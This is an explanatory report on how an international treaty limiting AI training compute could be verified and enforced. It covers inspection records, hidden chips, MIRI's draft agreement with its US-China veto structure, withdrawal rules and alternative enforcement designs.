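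The comparison fails in an important way, because past computation cannot be measured again. Nuclear inspectors who doubt the books can remeasure the plutonium, but AI inspectors who were not monitoring a chip while it ran can only examine whatever records remain. Stolen plutonium also stays in a form that instruments can detect, whereas a hidden training run produces a file. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

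The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also changes little, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The political precedent is weak too. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept much less inspection. An AI treaty would require inspections of the leading powers themselves. US and Soviet inspections of each other's missile sites are a closer precedent, but counting missiles is much easier than finding out what a computer has calculated.

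The IAEA also learned that correct accounts are not enough. Before 1991 it regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material but missed a secret weapons programme.

### Who would hold the records and the keys

The records that prove compliance could also reveal a laboratory's model weights, code and customers' data. Cryptographic keys are just as sensitive because, depending on the design, a key might let its holder read the logs, sign a chip's records as genuine, or issue the licences a locked chip needs to keep working. The parties to a treaty would have to decide who can see the records and who holds each key.

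If the host state keeps all the records, its secrets are safe, but its rivals must trust it not to rewrite them. It could reassure them by giving them a hash of each record, a short code calculated from its contents. Any change to the record would produce a different code. Inspectors would choose hashes at random and later ask for the matching records. A match would show that the record hadn't been altered since its hash was handed over, but not that it was accurate to begin with. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a model.

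A rival state would trust the evidence most if it held the records and licence keys itself, but the host would object because the rival could steal valuable designs or use the keys to shut down the host's data centres in a crisis. A treaty could require several parties to approve any shutdown. A milder arrangement would have a few of the host's own chips issue the licences while the rival watched. The rival would then learn of every licensed cluster but could not switch it off.

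Two rivals could also share control of a small "trusted cluster" for testing each other's records. The inspecting side would supply, secure and operate the computers. The inspected side would control the outer room, block radio signals, search people as they left and limit how much information came out. A result of "compliant" or "not compliant" is a single bit. Even if inspectors could take out a kilobyte a day, copying 800 gigabytes of weights would take more than two million years. But a few kilobytes could describe a valuable algorithm, so allowing more detailed answers would increase the risk to the inspected side. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also proposes a data centre that both sides have verified.

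An international agency has less reason than a national one to steal secrets or sabotage equipment, so states may let its staff in more readily. But it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national inspection office hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

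Shared control looks like the most realistic option for the United States and China. The host could keep the raw records and hand over hashes of them, a trusted cluster could run the tests, and neither side would hold the other's licence keys. This arrangement suits smaller countries less well. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to catch each other cheating, because each would want to expose the other. That is plausible as long as the two are rivals, but they might agree to overlook each other's breaches.

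### Hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. It concludes that finding hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous training runs come to need less compute.

A site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all of those below it. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

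If the hidden chips are like those in the ledger, a site with 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, the same time the unexplained 10% would take, while a site with 1,000 would need 289 days. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that if a state deliberately conceals its chips, inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

Sales records narrow the search. Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would still be ten times as many chips as in the ledger's cluster, though they would probably not all be in one place.

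The usual approach is to track chips rather than search for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour this approach because so few companies make advanced chips. Only three firms produce the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors at those companies and their customers' factories could register each new chip, and would then need to search only for chips that existed before the treaty. This is a good approach for future chips, but for existing ones inspectors would start from the state's own list. The dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment suggest how a state might try to make a false list look accurate.

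### False declarations

A state could try to fool the repeat calculations by joining pieces of different runs and presenting them as one. Almost every segment would then be genuine, so random checks would probably miss the join. Baker and colleagues recommend running a test that takes little compute on every segment to find these joins. Inspectors could also require the state to train on its data in a random order that it did not choose, which would defeat tricks that depend on arranging the data in a particular sequence. They could check, too, that the model has memorized its most recent training data especially well, as a model from a genuine run would.

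These defences are promising, but researchers have done only limited tests on them, and someone may invent an attack that defeats them all. They are also poorly suited to some kinds of training. In many forms of reinforcement learning, the model generates new training data as it goes, so nobody can fix a random order for the data in advance. Inspectors would also have to check how the model produced the data.

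The state could also hide a trick in its code, such as a "training" program that loads finished weights from a file instead of calculating them. To look for such tricks, inspectors could require the code to follow a standard structure, though that would slow down honest engineers who use unusual methods.

### Smaller and more efficient runs

Baker and colleagues accept that no treaty can keep a given capability out of reach forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see the purpose of verification as monitoring the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments that needed more time could also limit chip production, or even some research into better algorithms, but these limits would have serious drawbacks.

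If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, the permitted error in accounting for compute must also halve every year to keep hidden training runs from getting faster. A treaty that began with a permitted error of 1% would need to cut it to 0.1% in a little over three years, even if nobody built another chip.

Harack and colleagues try to meet this objection by designing for a worst case, in which algorithms improve rapidly and developers can train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Their scheme therefore covers small data centres as well as large ones. This makes it more durable, but it means inspecting many more sites and involving many companies that have nothing to do with advanced AI.

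### What works now and what needs research

The studies agree that inspectors could begin with simple methods and that states could not yet confidently check detailed rules on training. They differ more on how long the missing technology would take:

| | Usable now or soon | Needs research | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Visits, chip counts, cameras and interviews | Secure devices beside or inside chips | Under 2 years to design and test one type of device beside the chip; 3 to 5 years for secure chips |
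| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Chip features, network taps and sensors | Depends on funding, trials and attempts to break them |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool AI resources | Checks on what data centres compute | Achievable within 5 years of serious effort |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Tracking new chips, and finding large sites that nobody has tried to hide | Finding small or deliberately hidden sites | May not be possible below some size |
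| Ansari | Cloud billing records and rough power monitoring | Meters inside chips that count operations | 1.5 to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread widely |

The estimates conflict less than they seem to because they cover different work. Scher and Thiergart's two years cover designing and testing a device that technicians could add to existing chips. Ansari's figures total five and a half to eight years and include the wait for enough new chips with meters to replace the old ones. A government that wanted results this decade would therefore do better to start with add-on devices. Ansari also warns that chip production may not stay concentrated in a few companies for long, so if governments delay the research, factories could be much harder to monitor by the time the meters are ready.

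Research funding has been tiny compared with the industry. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware methods more generally. They want companies and governments to run trials and pay experts to attack the designs before any state relies on them.

One measure could work sooner because inspectors would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry users' text, but not the large volumes of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind. With the chips in the ledger, a single group would need about six years to complete a training run of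 10^25 FLOP. The limits would also hinder permitted work with images and video, and a new training method that needed less communication could defeat them.

Switching chips off is even simpler. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control known sites even with today's methods, because as a last resort they could cut the power and confirm that it stayed off. Their analysis doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which is the hardest part of any agreement between them, but it does show that a blunt treaty would be easier to check today than a precise one. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power, or is connected to only 127 others, without learning any secrets. The tools for confirming that a running chip is training only an approved model do not yet work reliably against a determined state.

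## A proposed treaty to limit AI training, and how it would be enforced

A treaty needs someone to set its limits and to act when inspectors report a breach. The most detailed plan for this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles of an agreement that the United States and China would adopt first and other countries would join later. They accept that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist, and they describe its numbers as guesses.

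The draft bans any attempt to build artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can test for that ability before a model exists, the draft treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as such an attempt. An accuser then has to prove only the run's size, not its purpose.

### What the treaty would limit

| Training run | Rule |
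|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer discloses its code and data first, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same limits. The ban starts at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's strictest duties. It would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low to leave a margin for uncertainty and for better algorithms. Exemptions could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

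Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a banned training run on a smaller, unmonitored cluster would be impractically slow. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for small clusters, because under the drafters' own timetable inspectors would register sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

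The treaty's most controversial articles restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week. The treaty would therefore restrict work on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and training across scattered sites. For the most sensitive topics, countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the research.

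Inspectors would interview researchers, track where former AI specialists work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. They acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed. American courts might also object. The US government has claimed since 1946 that some nuclear information is secret even if a private citizen works it out, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this claim is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb.

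### Who would control it

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under it would keep the register of chips, monitor training, define which research is restricted and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either member of the Council could veto the technical body's decisions.

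Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference held every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed. So a Brazilian company could face a new rule that only two foreign governments had accepted.

The US government says it will refuse this kind of transfer of authority to an intergovernmental body. Its veto over new rules would limit the loss of control. But a Chinese inspector could still stop a training run in California by declining to sign the approval, and no US president could overrule that decision without breaking the treaty.

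### Following a suspected breach

Suppose satellite images and an informant suggest that a country is using 10,000 undeclared H100s for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. At the speed assumed in the proposal, the run would take about four months. The technical body would collect the evidence and pass all of it to the United States and China, whose intelligence agencies would also investigate.

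Any party to the treaty could then raise the matter with the suspected party, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the answer was unconvincing, the accuser could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. If the Council agreed, the suspected party would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. If the Council found a breach, it could order closer monitoring, demand that the party give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on a data centre.

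These steps could take less than two weeks, quick enough to interrupt a four-month run. How well they work depends on who the suspect is:

| Step | Suspect outside the Council | The United States or China as suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining itself | Can stall for a few days | Can stall for longer, because it can block the next step |
| Challenge inspection | Cannot veto the visit, but must approve the inspectors | Can veto the visit |
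| Finding of a breach, and sanctions | Cannot veto them | Can veto them |
| Protective action by another country | Has no veto | Has no veto, but can threaten to retaliate |

The veto is the main weakness. No article stops a Council member from vetoing an inspection of itself or an ally. Scher and colleagues modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, and the suspect has no vote. A larger council could use that rule, but in a council of two the accuser would decide alone.

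The inspection limit also helps a violator. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If intelligence agencies had identified 200 equally likely locations for a small hidden cluster, a year's 20 inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it.

A dispute over the veto helped defeat the first plan for international control of nuclear technology. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal to the United Nations for a world authority over dangerous atomic work, saying, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto over punishment in the Security Council, where most members sided with Washington. It also wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before controls began. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the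 Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. Unlike Baruch's plan, MIRI's draft keeps the veto, which makes it easier for both powers to join but almost impossible for the Council to condemn either of them.

#### Acting without the Council

The draft lets a party take protective action alone, even if the Security Council vetoes it, when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The party would normally have to try sanctions and an appeal to the Council first. Its action must be proportionate and end once the threat has gone, and it must state its reasons publicly. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but a Council member with a veto that had used force could block a finding against itself.

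The accuser would therefore judge its own evidence, and governments sometimes misjudge such evidence badly. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. The drafters justify striking first as self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it permits earlier action.

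The drafters' examples include the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. A government considering a strike on a data centre in China or the United States would have to weigh the chance of nuclear war, whatever the target had promised about retaliation. Sanctions and covert sabotage are more believable threats against either country.

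### Leaving the treaty

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993, after inspectors found inconsistencies in its plutonium accounts, it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave, then suspended the notice one day before it ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions did not make it give up its weapons.

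Scher and colleagues cite this case and try to make leaving harder. A country would have to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face protective action after leaving. These terms prevent a country from escaping the treaty's limits by lawfully withdrawing, but they rely on the cooperation of a government that has already decided to leave.

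A government in a hurry would not wait twelve months. It could expel the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days. The drafters mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the text. Each power could install switches that can permanently disable the other's chips, several countries could jointly issue the licences that chips need to keep working, or the parties could keep important clusters in third countries. Each of these would prevent a quick exit, but a rival could also misuse it in an unrelated crisis.

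### Other designs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting the most advanced training continue under supervision. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an International AI Agency would certify the national rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Belfield argues that this approach suits chips better than nuclear goods because many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each nuclear-related item under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

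Stopping chip deliveries is much easier than ordering an air strike, so countries that import their chips would have good reason to take this penalty seriously. The penalty would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it would affect China less as Chinese manufacturers improve. Belfield accepts that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large data centres.

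Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that relies more on hardware. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they combine limits built into chips, a worldwide register of chips and their buyers, and export and production controls. They compare the built-in limits to payroll tax, which employers withhold before workers are paid, and fines or seizures to collecting back taxes. If a chip cannot exceed its limit, enforcing that limit does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish a powerful country. They acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready. They also suggest adjusting the compute limit whenever a model matches earlier test results with less compute, so that the limit keeps up with better algorithms.

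*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by a group of researchers in Mint, proposes going further and halting production of chips that can train new models. Factories would instead make chips that only run approved models, in some cases with the model's weights built into the circuits, while older chips were phased out. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more. It would solve the problem of the twelve-day breakout only once the old chips were gone.

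### Enforcement without a central body

Some people think the United States and China could hold each other to an agreement by threatening to respond in kind. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes would not require trust. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. The same threat could then help enforce the deal. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which rivals would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance.

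Suppose that each side answers a breach by cutting off supplies. America and its allies control the best chips and chipmaking machines, and China refines most of the rare earths that the industry needs. A country will keep the agreement if

**G < L × δ / (1 − δ)**

where G is again the gain from cheating, L is what the cut costs it each year, and δ is how much it values each year compared with the year before. If cheating is worth $100 billion, the cut costs $30 billion a year and δ is 0.8, the future losses add up to $120 billion and the country complies. If it expects a breakthrough to free it from foreign supplies within two years, the losses come to only about $43 billion, and it cheats. Reciprocity is therefore weakest just before a breakthrough, when the agreement matters most.

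Reciprocity also works only if each side can recognise when it is being punished. The US has changed its chip controls so often that Beijing might not be able to tell a response to cheating from ordinary trade policy. Without a neutral body to establish the facts, other countries would have only the accuser's word that cheating had occurred.

The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles is evidence for both sides of the argument. It had no central authority, but the two countries inspected each other and destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. The United States later concluded that Russia was breaking the treaty and eventually withdrew in 2019, which freed both countries to build the missiles again. If an AI treaty ended this way, the race it was meant to prevent would restart.

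MIRI's draft would work in much the same way between the United States and China, because each can veto the Council's verdict and would have to fall back on its own sanctions or threats. The draft would mainly have the power to compel other countries, though its technical body would still help by giving both sides the same evidence.

### Objections and replies

That imbalance is a serious objection in itself. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, opposes leaving the rules to two rivals. In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union asked the UN to consider a body that could set AI standards and verify compliance. Neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed. Scher and colleagues reply that a small Council can change rules quickly and could admit more members later. That explains why two governments might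 run the treaty, but not why the others should accept amendments they can't vote on.

Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and data centres. The drafters admit this but think the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might otherwise control the first superintelligence. This comparison assumes that someone could control it, but the drafters want a treaty mainly because they think developers are not on course to control it.

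The world would also lose any benefits that more capable general models might bring, and the United States would give up its lead. Existing models would keep running, and research on specific uses such as drug discovery could continue. Whether that is enough depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The drafters consider even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most put it lower. Some critics would prefer a short pause in which AI systems do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that systems able to solve the safety problem might already be too dangerous to use.

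Countries that stayed out of the treaty would threaten all those that joined. The drafters estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next country would probably take a couple of years. They propose denying chips to countries outside the treaty, imposing sanctions on them and, as a last resort, using force. Denying chips is the most practical option while so few companies can make them.

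The temptation to break the treaty near a breakthrough is harder to remove. The drafters reply that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, so cheating only seems beneficial. This argument deters cheating only if leaders believe it. A president whose advisers say their laboratory has found a safe method will see an enormous gain in cheating, and may fear that the other side has found one too. Keeping training far below the dangerous level makes this situation less likely, which is probably the best argument for setting the limits so low.

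Supporters of a treaty have to explain why governments would sign one. MIRI suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then adding secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, and finally binding limits. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the limited results of the US-China summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. Sanders (2026), an American senator, has urged Trump to negotiate a pause and a ban on superintelligence with Xi, and VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to ban superintelligence.

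MIRI hopes that an alarming accident could change minds quickly, but by then the model that caused it would already exist. The draft treaty mainly limits the training of new models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.
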